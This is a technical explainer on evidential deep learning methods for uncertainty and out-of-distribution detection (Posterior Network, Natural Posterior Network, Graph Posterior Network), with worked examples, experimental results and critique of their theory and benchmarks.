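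Batch normalisation follows the encoder. During training it subtracts the current batch's mean from each latent coordinate and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the latent positions close to the region where the flows have appreciable density. If every training item landed where the density is almost zero, small changes to the flows would hardly affect the loss, and training would stall.

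Each class has its own normalizing flow, which gives a normalised density p(z|c) over the latent space. The default is a radial flow, in which each step stretches or compresses space around an adjustable centre. It adds only 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in VGG16, one of the encoders in the experiments.

If the training set contains N_c items of class c, the pseudo-count and the Dirichlet parameter for that class are

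β_c = N_c × p(z|c) and α_c = 1 + β_c.

The 1 is the flat prior. N_c gives frequent classes more weight, as Bayes' rule would. Where two classes both have a density of 0.02, one with 1,000 training items gets 20 pseudo-counts and one with 100 gets 2.

Suppose there are two classes with 1,000 training items each. Three latent positions might give these results:

| Densities p(z\|1), p(z\|2) | Dirichlet | Mean | α₀ | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
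|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.001 | Dir(51,2) | (0.96, 0.04) | 53 | 0.161 | 0.009 |
| 0.03, 0.03 | Dir(31,31) | (0.50, 0.50) | 62 | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| near 0, near 0 | about Dir(1,1) | (0.50, 0.50) | about 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

The first position lies among items of class 1. The classes overlap at the second, so the model predicts even odds and has plenty of evidence for that prediction. The third is far from both classes. The second and third positions have the same mean, but their total evidence differs by a factor of about 30.

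### A limited budget of certainty

Bayes' rule shows what happens at the extremes. Let N be the size of the whole training set, p(z) the density of all its items together, and P(c|z) the share of class c among the items at z. Then N_c × p(z|c) = N × p(z) × P(c|z). Adding the prior and summing over K classes gives α₀ = K + N × p(z), and the mean prediction for class c is

m_c = (1 + N p(z) P(c|z)) / (K + N p(z)).

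With the vacuity u = K/α₀, this becomes a weighted average:

m_c = u × (1/K) + (1 − u) × P(c|z).

Where p(z) is very high, N × p(z) is large, u approaches 0, and the prediction approaches the class shares given by the flows. The Dirichlet's variance also approaches 0, so only aleatoric uncertainty remains. Where p(z) is very low, u approaches 1 and the prediction approaches 1/K for every class. Enlarging the training set has the same effect as raising the density, provided p(z) is not zero.

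The limits depend on the density being low away from the data, and normalisation pushes it down there. Because p(z|c) integrates to 1, the pseudo-counts for class c integrate to N_c over the latent space, and those for all classes integrate to N. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Training concentrates it at the positions of training items, which leaves little for the rest of the space.

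The budget limits how much of the space can have high evidence, but not how high the evidence can be at any single point. With 1,000 items in a class, the region where its pseudo-count is 50 or more can have a volume of at most 1,000/50 = 20. If the encoder packed the whole class evenly into a region of volume 0.01, the density there would be 100 and each point would have a pseudo-count of 100,000.

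The budget limits total evidence over latent positions, but the total over all possible inputs remains unlimited, which was one of Charpentier and colleagues' own objections to Prior Networks. One reviewer of their paper pointed out that the encoder may map several inputs to the same latent position. If the encoder places a photograph of a tractor among the cats, the tractor receives the cats' evidence, and no density estimate over latent positions can tell them apart. The reviewer suggested the more modest defence that features learned for classification may show whether the network can classify an input, even if they cannot show whether the input is anomalous in general.

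### The loss

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. For a training item of class y, the loss is

loss = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λ × H(Dir(α)),

where ψ is again the digamma function and H is the differential entropy. The first two terms are the outer cross-entropy. The last term is the entropy regulariser, which rewards spread-out Dirichlets. Charpentier and colleagues set its weight λ to 10⁻⁵.

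If class 1 is correct, the outer cross-entropy is 1 for the flat Dir(1,1), 0.70 for Dir(31,31) and 0.039 for Dir(51,2). If class 2 is correct, it is 3.54 for Dir(51,2). The loss therefore rewards evidence for the right class and heavily penalises evidence for the wrong one. The entropy of Dir(51,2) is −2.40, so at this weight the regulariser adds only 0.00002 to its loss.

With λ = 1, the loss would be the standard objective of variational inference with a flat prior (the negative of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO), up to a constant. Variational inference approximates a Bayesian posterior by the closest member of a simple family. The reviewers noticed that with λ = 1 the loss would also match the reverse-KL loss of Prior Networks with β = 1. The densities are the newer part of the model, and the meta-review asked Charpentier and colleagues to tone down the claim that the loss was a contribution.

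They also have to be the main limit on how much evidence the network assigns. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) prove that a network free to output any amount of evidence minimises this kind of loss by assigning 1/λ pseudo-counts to the observed class of each training item, regardless of the size of the training set. At λ = 10⁻⁵, that is 100,000 pseudo-counts per item.

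Charpentier and colleagues found that changing λ had fairly little effect on their scores. Tests on a successor model in Charpentier's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024), gave mostly similar results, although setting the weight too high did more damage when the training labels were clean than when they were noisy. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) uses PostNet as a baseline with the same six latent dimensions and radial flow, but sets λ to 10⁻⁶.

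### Why a pseudo-count is not a count

A density is an amount per unit of volume, so multiplying it by N_c gives items per unit of volume. To get a number of items, we would also have to multiply by the volume of a region. Carlotti and colleagues justify density-based evidence in this way, as the expected number of training items in a small region around the input. PostNet's formula has no volume term, which amounts to choosing a region of volume 1, and it is unclear what that volume means in the learned latent space.

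The consequences are clearest for a standard normal distribution, the usual starting point of a flow. In H dimensions its density at the peak is (2π)^(−H/2). A class with 1,000 training items distributed this way would get the following evidence at its very centre:

| Latent dimensions | Peak density | Pseudo-counts from 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 159 |
| 6 | 0.0040 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.00010 | 0.10 |
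| 16 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 |
| 32 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In 16 dimensions, even an item at the peak of the density for a class with 1,000 examples would receive almost no evidence and a flat prediction. In six dimensions, most items would still receive little evidence because they lie some way from the peak. At a typical squared distance of 6, the density is lower than at the peak by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the pseudo-count is 0.2.

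A trained network can avoid this by packing each class more tightly, since the encoder and the flows adapt to each other. But the evidence then depends on how far training has compressed the latent space. Halving all distances in six dimensions multiplies every density by 2⁶ = 64, so the 4 pseudo-counts at the peak become 258. In 16 dimensions the factor is 65,536.

Changing the scale also changes the predictions. In the first row of the worked example, the evidence was 50 to 1 and the model gave class 1 a probability of 0.96. Doubling all distances divides both pseudo-counts by 64, which leaves Dir(1.78, 1.02) and a probability of 0.64. The data, the class shares and the order of the inputs by total evidence stay the same. A uniform change of scale does not harm OOD detection by α₀, but it can make the same classifier overconfident or underconfident. Batch normalisation provides a conventional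 scale, but its usual form includes an adjustable factor for each coordinate, so training can stretch or shrink the space again.

Uneven stretching can also change the order of the densities. Suppose one position has density 0.4 and another 0.2. If a different encoder stretches the space around the first position fourfold and leaves the second alone, the densities become 0.1 and 0.2, so the input that was rated more familiar is now rated less familiar. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes a general argument of this kind. Even under a perfect density model, an input's density depends on which of several equivalent representations is used, and whether the input is an outlier should not depend on that choice.

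Charpentier and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 32 latent dimensions on four datasets. Scores held up at 6 and 10 and dropped at 32 on all four. They advise using no more dimensions than there are classes, which leaves room for each class to have its own direction. They did not test whether vanishing pseudo-counts caused the drop, but that explanation would fit the arithmetic. It would also fit the design of the group's next model, *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), which enlarges the budget as the dimension grows.

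### How the original experiments worked

Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet on two tabular datasets and two image datasets. Segment has 2,310 image regions, each described by 18 attributes, and Sensorless Drive has 58,509 sets of motor current measurements, each with 49 attributes. They removed one class (sky) from Segment's training data and two classes from Sensorless Drive's, and used the removed classes as OOD data. They also tested whether networks trained on MNIST could detect Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST) as OOD, and whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could detect SVHN. The results are averages over five trained models and five random splits, with 60 per cent of the data used for training.

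The results are AUC-PR values with familiar items as the positive class. The "epistemic" score is α₀ for Dirichlet models. For an ensemble of ten networks, or ten dropout runs, it is the inverse of the variance in the predicted class's probability. The "aleatoric" score is the highest mean class probability.

Charpentier and colleagues used uniform random noise in place of real OOD data to train most of the Prior Networks in these comparisons, arguing that a fair test could not use the actual test datasets. The two exceptions were reverse-KL networks, one for MNIST that trained with FashionMNIST and one for CIFAR-10 that trained with CIFAR-100. Two reviewers objected that the noise-trained Prior Networks did much worse than their inventors had reported. The paper also leaves out Sensoy et al.'s model, which would have been a natural comparison because, like the Posterior Network, it needs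 no OOD data. Another reviewer pointed out that the submission had wrongly described that model as needing such data.

### Results on tabular data

PostNet was much better than the other methods at OOD detection on both tabular datasets. The table below gives the results for Sensorless Drive, where "Distilled" is a single Dirichlet network trained to imitate an ensemble. The Brier score here is the average length of the error vector, multiplied by 100, so it is not on the same scale as the squared version defined earlier.

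| Model | Accuracy | Brier (lower is better) | Epistemic OOD AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 89.3 | 28.9 | 40.6 |
| Ensemble | 99.4 | 2.5 | 50.6 |
| Distilled | 93.7 | 44.9 | 31.2 |
| Prior Network, forward KL | 94.8 | 21.5 | 33.2 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 99.4 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
| PostNet, radial flow | 98.0 | 5.5 | 88.7 |

Guessing would score 50 on an even mix of familiar and OOD items, so the ensemble's variance would be almost useless here, and both Prior Networks would tend to be more confident about the missing classes than about the familiar ones. Results on Segment were similar, with PostNet scoring 98.1, the ensemble 58.1 and the reverse-KL network 51.0. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 in the training data, but new items can have values outside that range. They suggest this is one reason why tables are hard for the other methods.

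The Brier comparison with Prior Networks is less informative. Their training target puts 100 pseudo-counts on the labelled class and 1 on each of the other eight, so the mean probability of the correct class is only 0.93. A Prior Network that reproduced this target perfectly would still score 7.9, so the choice of target accounts for much of the deficit.

### Results on images

The differences on images were smaller and depended on how the ensemble was scored. The next table shows both scores for both methods. The last row uses a larger encoder and the usual CIFAR-10 split, with more training data.

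| Test | Ensemble, variance | Ensemble, top probability | PostNet, α₀ | PostNet, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against KMNIST | 96.5 | 97.1 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 96.8 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, small network | 55.2 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, VGG16 | 75.1 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |

On epistemic scores alone, PostNet wins three of the four tests, once by a wide margin. But the ensemble's top probability, which needs no special measure of epistemic uncertainty, beats both PostNet scores in every row. One reviewer complained that the full comparison with ensembles was in the supplement. PostNet's remaining advantage over an ensemble on these tests is that it needs one network instead of ten.

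The variance score may also put the ensemble at a disadvantage. For a Dirichlet, the variance of a class probability with mean m is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1), so it depends on the mean as well as on the evidence. One reviewer proposed dividing m(1 − m) by the variance, which recovers α₀ + 1 and makes the comparison more equal. Another asked for mutual information, which Charpentier and colleagues added for MNIST. It barely changed the results there, with the ensemble's score against KMNIST rising from 97.2 to 97.4. They did not report it for CIFAR-10, where the gap between the ensemble's two scores is largest.

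CIFAR-10 scores also need a different baseline. The worst Prior Networks scored 17.8 in a test with unscaled SVHN images. A completely reversed ranking would give exactly this score with 12,000 familiar test images (20 per cent of CIFAR-10) and 26,032 OOD images, the size of the SVHN test set. Guessing would score about 32 with that mix, so PostNet's 72.8 is further above chance than it looks.

The Prior Networks did better with realistic training data. On the usual CIFAR-10 split, the Prior Network trained with CIFAR-100 scored 73.4, with a standard error of 2.3. PostNet scored 75.6, which is within one standard error. On MNIST, training with noise was sometimes enough, and the forward-KL network trained this way scored 98.2 against FashionMNIST, slightly above PostNet. The paper's main MNIST comparison includes only the reverse-KL versions of the Prior Networks.

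PostNet's scores varied with the encoder. With VGG16 and the 60 per cent split, it scored 77.7 against SVHN. With a ResNet, which was more accurate, it scored 72.3. A simple convolutional encoder scored 72.8 in one set of results and 57.7 in another, although its accuracy was slightly higher in the second (78.6 per cent, compared with 76.5). A reviewer questioned the 84.9 per cent accuracy with VGG16 because the same architecture can exceed 92 per cent. Part of the shortfall came from the smaller training set, since accuracy rose to 90.1 per cent on the usual split.

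### Unscaled inputs and corrupted images

The strongest evidence for the design comes from the test on unscaled images, whose pixel values run to 255 instead of 1. Prior Networks had failed this test. PostNet scored 100 on both unscaled KMNIST and unscaled FashionMNIST, where the ensemble scored 42.3 and 37.7. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, PostNet again scored 100 and the ensemble scored 90.0. With VGG16 on the usual split, PostNet scored 92.1 and the ensemble scored 24.4.

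Multiplying the pixels by 255 usually sends the encoder's output far from the training positions. Batch normalisation does not pull it back, because at prediction time it uses the averages stored during training. The budget forces the density that far out to be close to zero, which is why this test suits PostNet. However, a simple check that pixel values lie in the permitted range would catch all of these inputs, so the test is better evidence about extrapolation than about the unfamiliar images that a deployed system would meet.

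Charpentier and colleagues also tested a more realistic case by applying 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. As severity increased, PostNet's average total evidence fell more than any other method's confidence, while its accuracy stayed high. The baselines remained about as confident, even when they made more mistakes.

### Which parts matter

Ablations remove one component at a time. The first variant drops the flows and outputs evidence directly, much as a Prior Network does, but keeps PostNet's loss. The second keeps the flows but replaces the loss with cross-entropy. The last two train the encoder first and then fit the flows to it, one with batch normalisation and one without.

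| Variant | Sensorless Drive: accuracy | Sensorless Drive: OOD | Segment: accuracy | Segment: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PostNet | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| No flows | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Flows added afterwards, with batch normalisation | 98.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Flows added afterwards, without it | 15.1 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 58.4 |

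Removing the flows lowered OOD detection on Sensorless Drive by 58 points, but it also ruined the classifier, so the low score could partly reflect failed training. The evidence from Segment is clearer because accuracy fell by only 3 points there, while OOD detection fell by 63. Changing the loss had a much smaller effect on both datasets.

Fitting the flows after training the network would let people add uncertainty estimates to a network they already have. This worked very well on Segment and less well on Sensorless Drive. Without batch normalisation it failed on both, which fits the explanation that the flows need to start where the data are.

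A normalised density is not enough by itself. Charpentier and colleagues also tried mixtures of Gaussians, which are normalised, and a mixture with six components scored 60.6 on Sensorless Drive. They attribute the generally weaker results of mixtures to a lack of flexibility. But more flexibility did not always help, as radial flows with 2, 6 and 10 steps scored 98.0, 88.7 and 87.9. The 2-step flow was the best detector of the three but the least accurate classifier, with an accuracy of 96.1 per cent.

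None of these experiments had more than ten classes. A reviewer asked whether ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, would require 1,000 flows. At the default size, they would add only 80,000 parameters, but every prediction would need 1,000 density evaluations, and each flow could learn only from examples of its own class.

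## The Natural Posterior Network: classes, quantities and counts, 2021–2022

The Posterior Network needs a separate flow for every class, and it cannot predict quantities or counts, which have no classes. The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) uses a single flow and can predict classes, quantities or counts. Charpentier and colleagues released it in 2021 and gave a talk on it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022.

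### One update rule for three kinds of target

NatPN relies on the exponential family, a large group of distributions that share the form

P(y|θ) = h(y) × exp(θ·u(y) − A(θ)).

Here y is the target and θ holds the distribution's parameters. The sufficient statistic u(y) contains all the information that y gives about θ. A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and h(y) is a factor that does not depend on θ. The family includes the categorical distribution for classes, the normal for quantities and the Poisson for counts, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour.

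Every distribution in the family has a conjugate prior of the form

Q(θ|χ, n) ∝ exp(n × (θ·χ − A(θ))).

It behaves like a record of n imaginary observations whose average sufficient statistic is χ (chi). χ describes what the observations were like, including how noisy they were, and n is the evidence. For a Dirichlet, χ is the mean and n is the total evidence α₀, so αₖ = nχₖ.

For each input, the network predicts χ and n for a batch of imaginary observations and adds them to a fixed prior:

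n_post = n_prior + n,

χ_post = (n_prior × χ_prior + n × χ) / (n_prior + n).

The new χ is a weighted average of the prior and the prediction, and the weights are the two amounts of evidence.

For a Poisson target, the conjugate prior is a gamma distribution over the expected count, with shape nχ and rate n, so its mean is χ and its variance is χ/n. Suppose the prior has χ = 1 and n = 1, and the network predicts χ = 5 with n = 9. The posterior evidence is 10 and the posterior χ is (1 × 1 + 9 × 5)/10 = 4.6, which gives Gamma(46, 10), with variance 0.46. If the network had predicted the same χ with evidence of only 0.01, the posterior χ would be 1.04, close to the prior value of 1.

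Charpentier and colleagues use these priors:

| Target | Distribution | Sufficient statistic | Second-order distribution | Prior χ | Prior n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Categorical | 1 for the observed class, 0 for the rest | Dirichlet | 1/K for each class | K |
| Quantity | Normal | y and y² | Normal-Inverse-Gamma | 0 and 100 | 1 |
| Count | Poisson | y | Gamma | 1 | 1 |

The prior is the model's default prediction for unfamiliar inputs, so it should be cautious. For classes it is the flat Dirichlet, but the default for counts is less cautious. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so in the example above the total variance is 4.6 + 0.46 = 5.06 for the familiar input and 1 + 1 = 2 at the prior. The unfamiliar input therefore gets the narrower forecast, and only the low value of n shows that little evidence supports it.

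Choosing a default prediction that is meaningful in the application avoids part of this problem. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) extends NatPN to predict how a cell's gene activity changes after an experimenter disturbs a gene. Its prior is the gene activity of an undisturbed cell. The model therefore makes similar predictions for a gene unlike any in the training data and a gene with no effect, but the evidence is low for the first and high for the second.

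For quantities, the rule replaces the two counts in the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, ν and α, with a single count, n = ν = 2α. This removes the spare parameter that Meinert and colleagues found in deep evidential regression. The centre, width and degrees of freedom of the Student-t now determine the three remaining parameters.

The prior for quantities has a standard deviation of 10, about ten times the spread of the rescaled targets, so outweighing it takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 0.25, so χ = (0, 0.25). With evidence of 99, the second entry of the posterior χ is (100 + 99 × 0.25)/100 = 1.25, five times the predicted variance. With evidence of 9,999, it is 0.26. The evidence n therefore affects the forecast as well as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

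### One encoder, one decoder, one flow

An encoder maps the input to a latent position z, as in the Posterior Network. A linear decoder then computes χ from z. For classes, this is an ordinary softmax output. A normalizing flow fitted to all the training data together gives the density p(z), and the evidence is

n = N_H × p(z),

where N_H is the certainty budget. In the Posterior Network, the class densities determine both the mean prediction and the evidence. Here the decoder handles the mean, and the density only sets how far the prediction moves away from the prior.

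With ten classes, NatPN saves little time over the Posterior Network. On a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, NatPN took 76 milliseconds, the Posterior Network 89, and a Prior Network, which has no flow, 62. An ensemble of five took 362. NatPN's advantage over the Posterior Network should widen with more classes, although Hofman and colleagues run the Posterior Network on ImageNet with a flow for every class.

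The loss has the same two parts as before: minus the expected log-likelihood under the second-order distribution, and an entropy regulariser with weight λ. For a Poisson target y and a Gamma(a, b) output, the first part is

loss = a/b − y × (ψ(a) − ln b) + ln(y!).

If the true count is 5, this gives 1.81 for Gamma(46, 10) and 8.67 for the prior, so training favors more evidence where the network predicts well. The encoder, flow and decoder train together. Before and after this joint training, Charpentier and colleagues also fit the flow to the latent positions for most datasets, with the encoder and decoder frozen. They found this improved the uncertainty estimates for more complex flows and datasets.

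### A budget that grows with the latent space

The Posterior Network's budget equals the number of training items, and its pseudo-counts can vanish in a latent space with many dimensions. If latent positions follow a standard normal distribution in H dimensions, the average density at those positions is (4π)^(−H/2), which shrinks exponentially as H grows. Charpentier and colleagues address this problem.

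They therefore increase the budget exponentially with H and choose between e^(H/2), e^H and (4π)^(H/2) by trial. The last would make the average evidence exactly 1 for a standard normal. In 16 dimensions, the three budgets are about 3,000, 8.9 million and 620 million.

They compared these with budgets of 1 and the training-set size, in 60 combinations of budget, latent dimension and flow. A budget of 1 in four dimensions gave a CIFAR-10 accuracy of only 43 to 54 per cent. Too little evidence keeps every prediction near the prior, so the decoder has little influence on the loss. Cheng and colleagues add a term to their loss to address a related problem, vanishing gradients where evidence is low.

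The experimental results support scaling the budget less strongly than the arithmetic does. In 16 and 32 dimensions, accuracy was 86.1 to 88.0 per cent with the training-set size as the budget and 87.8 to 88.3 per cent with e^H. In four dimensions, accuracy was higher with the training-set size. The reported MNIST model had 16 dimensions and a budget of about 3,000, far below its 48,000 training images, but still classified 99.5 per cent of the test digits correctly. The encoder and flow had presumably packed the digits much more tightly than a standard normal would.

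Scaling the budget also means that the evidence at a given latent position need not rise with more training data, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall as data accumulate. Doubling the training data with more of the same kind leaves both the fitted density and the budget roughly unchanged. Within one dataset, the evidence can still rank sparse regions below dense ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

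Charpentier and colleagues prove that NatPN's evidence vanishes far from the training data. Specifically, for almost any input x, the evidence at δx tends to zero and the prediction returns to the prior as the number δ grows without limit.

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes z = Vx + a within each one, for some matrix V and vector a. As δ grows, the point δx moves along a ray from the origin and eventually stays in one region. From then on z = δVx + a, so the latent position moves away in a straight line unless Vx is zero.

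The argument needs two more assumptions. First, the rows of V must be linearly independent, so that no latent coordinate is a combination of the others. Vx is then zero only for a set of inputs with no volume, which explains the "almost" in the theorem. Second, the density must have bounded slopes. If such a density kept returning to some fixed positive height, it would have infinitely many sizeable bumps and an infinite integral. Its integral is 1, so it must fade to zero. Charpentier and colleagues show this directly for Gaussian mixtures and radial flows. The result also holds for regression and counts, whereas earlier work they cite had a similar guarantee only for classification.

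However, the theorem covers one direction at a time. An encoder that takes two numbers and keeps only the first satisfies both assumptions. The input (1, 1,000,000) is very far from training data near the origin, but its latent position is 1, the same as for (1, 0), so it gets the same evidence. Multiplying this input by 1,000 moves its latent position to 1,000, as the theorem requires, but at every distance from the data, other inputs still receive full evidence.

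According to an appendix to the paper, if the rows are independent, a change to the input in any direction changes the latent position. This cannot be true when the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the reported model had 16 latent dimensions, so in each region an image can change in at least 3,056 independent directions without moving its latent position.

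The theorem also does not apply to most of the unfamiliar inputs that matter in practice. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a valid image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. If the encoder places a photograph of a tractor among the cats, the network assigns it evidence as if it were a cat. This failure is related to what researchers call feature collapse.

### An ensemble that adds evidence

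Charpentier and colleagues also combine five NatPN models into an ensemble, NatPE. Instead of averaging the members' predictions with equal weights, NatPE treats each member's output as a further batch of observations and adds all of them to a single prior:

χ_post = (n_prior × χ_prior + Σₖ nₖχₖ) / (n_prior + Σₖ nₖ), n_post = n_prior + Σₖ nₖ.

A member that assigns little evidence to an unfamiliar input therefore has little influence. In the Poisson example, suppose a second network predicts χ = 20 with evidence of only 0.1. The combined χ is (1 + 45 + 2)/10.1 = 4.75, close to the first network's 4.6. If no member has any evidence, the ensemble returns the prior.

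Adding the members' evidence assumes that it is independent, although all the members learned from the same data. Five identical networks with evidence of 9 each would give a total of 46, compared with 10 for one network, without adding any information.

Disagreement between members does not lower the evidence either. Suppose one member is certain of the first of two classes, another is certain of the second, and each has evidence of 100. An ordinary ensemble would count this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but NatPE returns Dir(101, 101), which represents strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely. For quantities, equally weighted predictions of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, combine into a noise variance of about 5, so the disagreement becomes part of the aleatoric estimate.

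### Results on CIFAR-10

The classification tests followed the Posterior Network's and used AUC-PR, with familiar items as the positive class. The OOD sets for CIFAR-10 were SVHN house numbers, CelebA face photographs, and images with unscaled pixel values. In the table, the epistemic score is the evidence, except for the plain ensemble, where it is the variance of the predicted class's probability. The entropy column uses the entropy of the predicted class distribution.

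| Model | Accuracy | SVHN, epistemic | SVHN, entropy | CelebA, epistemic | Unscaled, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 90.0 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Distilled ensemble | 84.0 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 75.9 | 15.8 |
| PostNet | 88.0 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| NatPN | 87.9 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| NatPE (five NatPNs) | 89.2 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 82.1 | 98.9 |

Against SVHN, the plain ensemble's 82.5 is clearly better than the Posterior Network's 79.2 and NatPN's 77.8. The gap between the Posterior Network and NatPN is within the reported errors. The order is the same for AUROC, with 85.7 for the ensemble, 84.3 for the Posterior Network and 81.7 for NatPN. For every model in the table, entropy detected SVHN's house numbers better than the epistemic score did. NatPE had the best epistemic scores in all three tests, but it needs as many networks as the plain ensemble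 and beat it on SVHN by less than a point.

NatPN's SVHN score is also a best case, because the paper's main comparison uses the combination with the highest epistemic scores on both SVHN and CelebA out of the 60 in the tuning study. Choosing by accuracy on familiar images would not have singled out this combination, since twenty others were at least as accurate, with SVHN scores ranging from 41.0 to 72.5.

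On the motor measurements of Sensorless Drive, NatPN's use of one flow instead of one per class seems to have hurt performance more. NatPN scored 79.5 on the two missing classes and the Posterior Network scored 92.6, both far above the ensemble's 32.6.

### Results on quantities and counts

The Bike Sharing task was to predict hourly rentals from 11 attributes, such as the weather. Charpentier and colleagues removed the date, month and season from the inputs, trained only on summer records and used the other seasons as OOD data. They tried both a normal and a Poisson target distribution. The table gives the typical error in rentals, the calibration error (lower is better) and the AUROC of the epistemic score for each season.

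| Model | Error | Calibration error | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, normal | 48.0 | 5.9 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| Deep evidential regression | 49.6 | 3.8 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| NatPN, normal | 49.9 | 2.0 | 87.7 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Ensemble, Poisson | 48.2 | 55.3 | 95.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| NatPN, Poisson | 51.8 | 31.0 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

Deep evidential regression barely beat guessing, while NatPN beat the ensemble in every season. Switching either model to a Poisson target helped more than replacing the ensemble with NatPN, but it made calibration much worse. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the Poisson distribution does not suit this task. A Poisson forecast of 100 rentals has a standard deviation of 10, which is far too small if errors are typically around 50.

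Poisson training was also fragile. In all 20 settings with a four-dimensional latent space, the typical error was at least 777 rentals, and in some it exceeded 100,000. Larger latent spaces usually gave much lower errors, especially with more flexible flows.

The next test used small tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. Models learned to predict either the movement of a robot arm or the strength of concrete, and the OOD inputs came from other tables that also had eight columns. NatPN and the ensemble's epistemic score both detected them perfectly in every case. This suggests that the test was easy, although deep evidential regression scored as low as 34.4. NatPE had worse calibration than the plain ensemble on both tasks. On the robot arm, its calibration error was 5.5, compared with 2.0 for a single NatPN.

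The largest regression test was depth estimation on NYU Depth v2, with about 50,000 indoor images and one training run per model. Deep evidential regression was slightly more accurate than NatPN, with a typical error of 28.9 centimetres compared with 29.7, and slightly better calibrated. NatPN was much better at OOD detection. The figures below are AUC-PR values:

| Model and score | Classrooms | Churches | Driving scenes |
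|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, epistemic | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Dropout, entropy | 95.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Deep evidential regression, epistemic | 70.2 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| NatPN, epistemic | 89.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| NatPN, entropy | 94.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

Entropy, which the paper uses as its aleatoric score, was again the better detector for NatPN, and dropout's entropy did about as well. NatPN's entropy reflects low evidence as well as noise, because low evidence pulls the prediction towards a high-entropy prior. This would explain why it also detects unscaled CIFAR-10 images, with a score of 93.7 compared with 25.3 for the ensemble's entropy. But dropout has no such prior, so its success on depth images suggests that predicted noise alone works fairly well on this task.

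### Limits the developers acknowledge

NatPN can detect only changes in features that its latent space represents, and training shapes that space for one task. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If its latent space contains no information about colour, the network will probably fail to detect a change of colour, however unusual. They consider this dependence on the task a reasonable choice in practice. The dependence also means that the detector needs labelled data.

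No theorem covers inputs close to the training data. The quality of the estimates there depends on how well training converged, on the encoder and on whether the chosen distribution suits the target. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a risk remains with OOD inputs that resemble familiar ones. Their CIFAR-10 tests do not measure that risk, because they excluded CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for containing animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

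In his later thesis, Charpentier tested how design choices affect the results. On CIFAR-100, changing only the learning rates of the encoder and of the part that estimates uncertainty made NatPN's accuracy vary from 1 to 72 per cent. The type and size of the encoder and the latent dimension also had a large effect, while the prior had a relatively small one. Extra constraints meant to keep different inputs apart in the latent space did not improve the balance between detecting OOD inputs and classifying shifted ones correctly, and sometimes made it worse.

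## Posterior networks for graphs, from 2021

The Posterior Network and NatPN assess every input separately. That suits photographs, which are usually unrelated, but many datasets consist of linked items. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node has features, such as the words in the paper's abstract, and a label, such as its subject. Node classification means predicting every node's label from the features, the edges and a few known labels, often 5 per cent of the total.

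Standard classifiers assume that each example is drawn independently from the same source. This assumption fails in a citation graph, because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. Even after reading a paper's abstract, we can learn more about its subject from the papers it cites. The tendency of similar nodes to link is called homophily, and graph neural networks use it by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

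The links also make it harder to judge how much evidence a prediction has. A paper with a garbled abstract may have twenty neighbours that all belong to one subject, while another with an ordinary abstract may cite papers from several fields.

### The Graph Posterior Network

*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) starts from three axioms about how uncertainty should behave in a homophilic graph. First, without neighbours, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features and should be more uncertain when those features are less like the training data. Second, if a node's own features provide more evidence, its neighbours' epistemic uncertainty should fall. Third, a node's aleatoric uncertainty should be higher if its neighbours' own predictions are ambiguous or conflict with one another.

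The Graph Posterior Network (GPN) first runs a Posterior Network on each node's features alone, with a certainty budget that grows with the latent dimension, as in NatPN. GPN then spreads the resulting feature-level pseudo-counts along the edges. For node v and class c, the spread pseudo-count is

β_c(v) = Σ_u Π(v,u) × β_c^feature(u),

where the sum runs over all nodes u, including v. Adding 1 for the flat prior gives the Dirichlet parameter.

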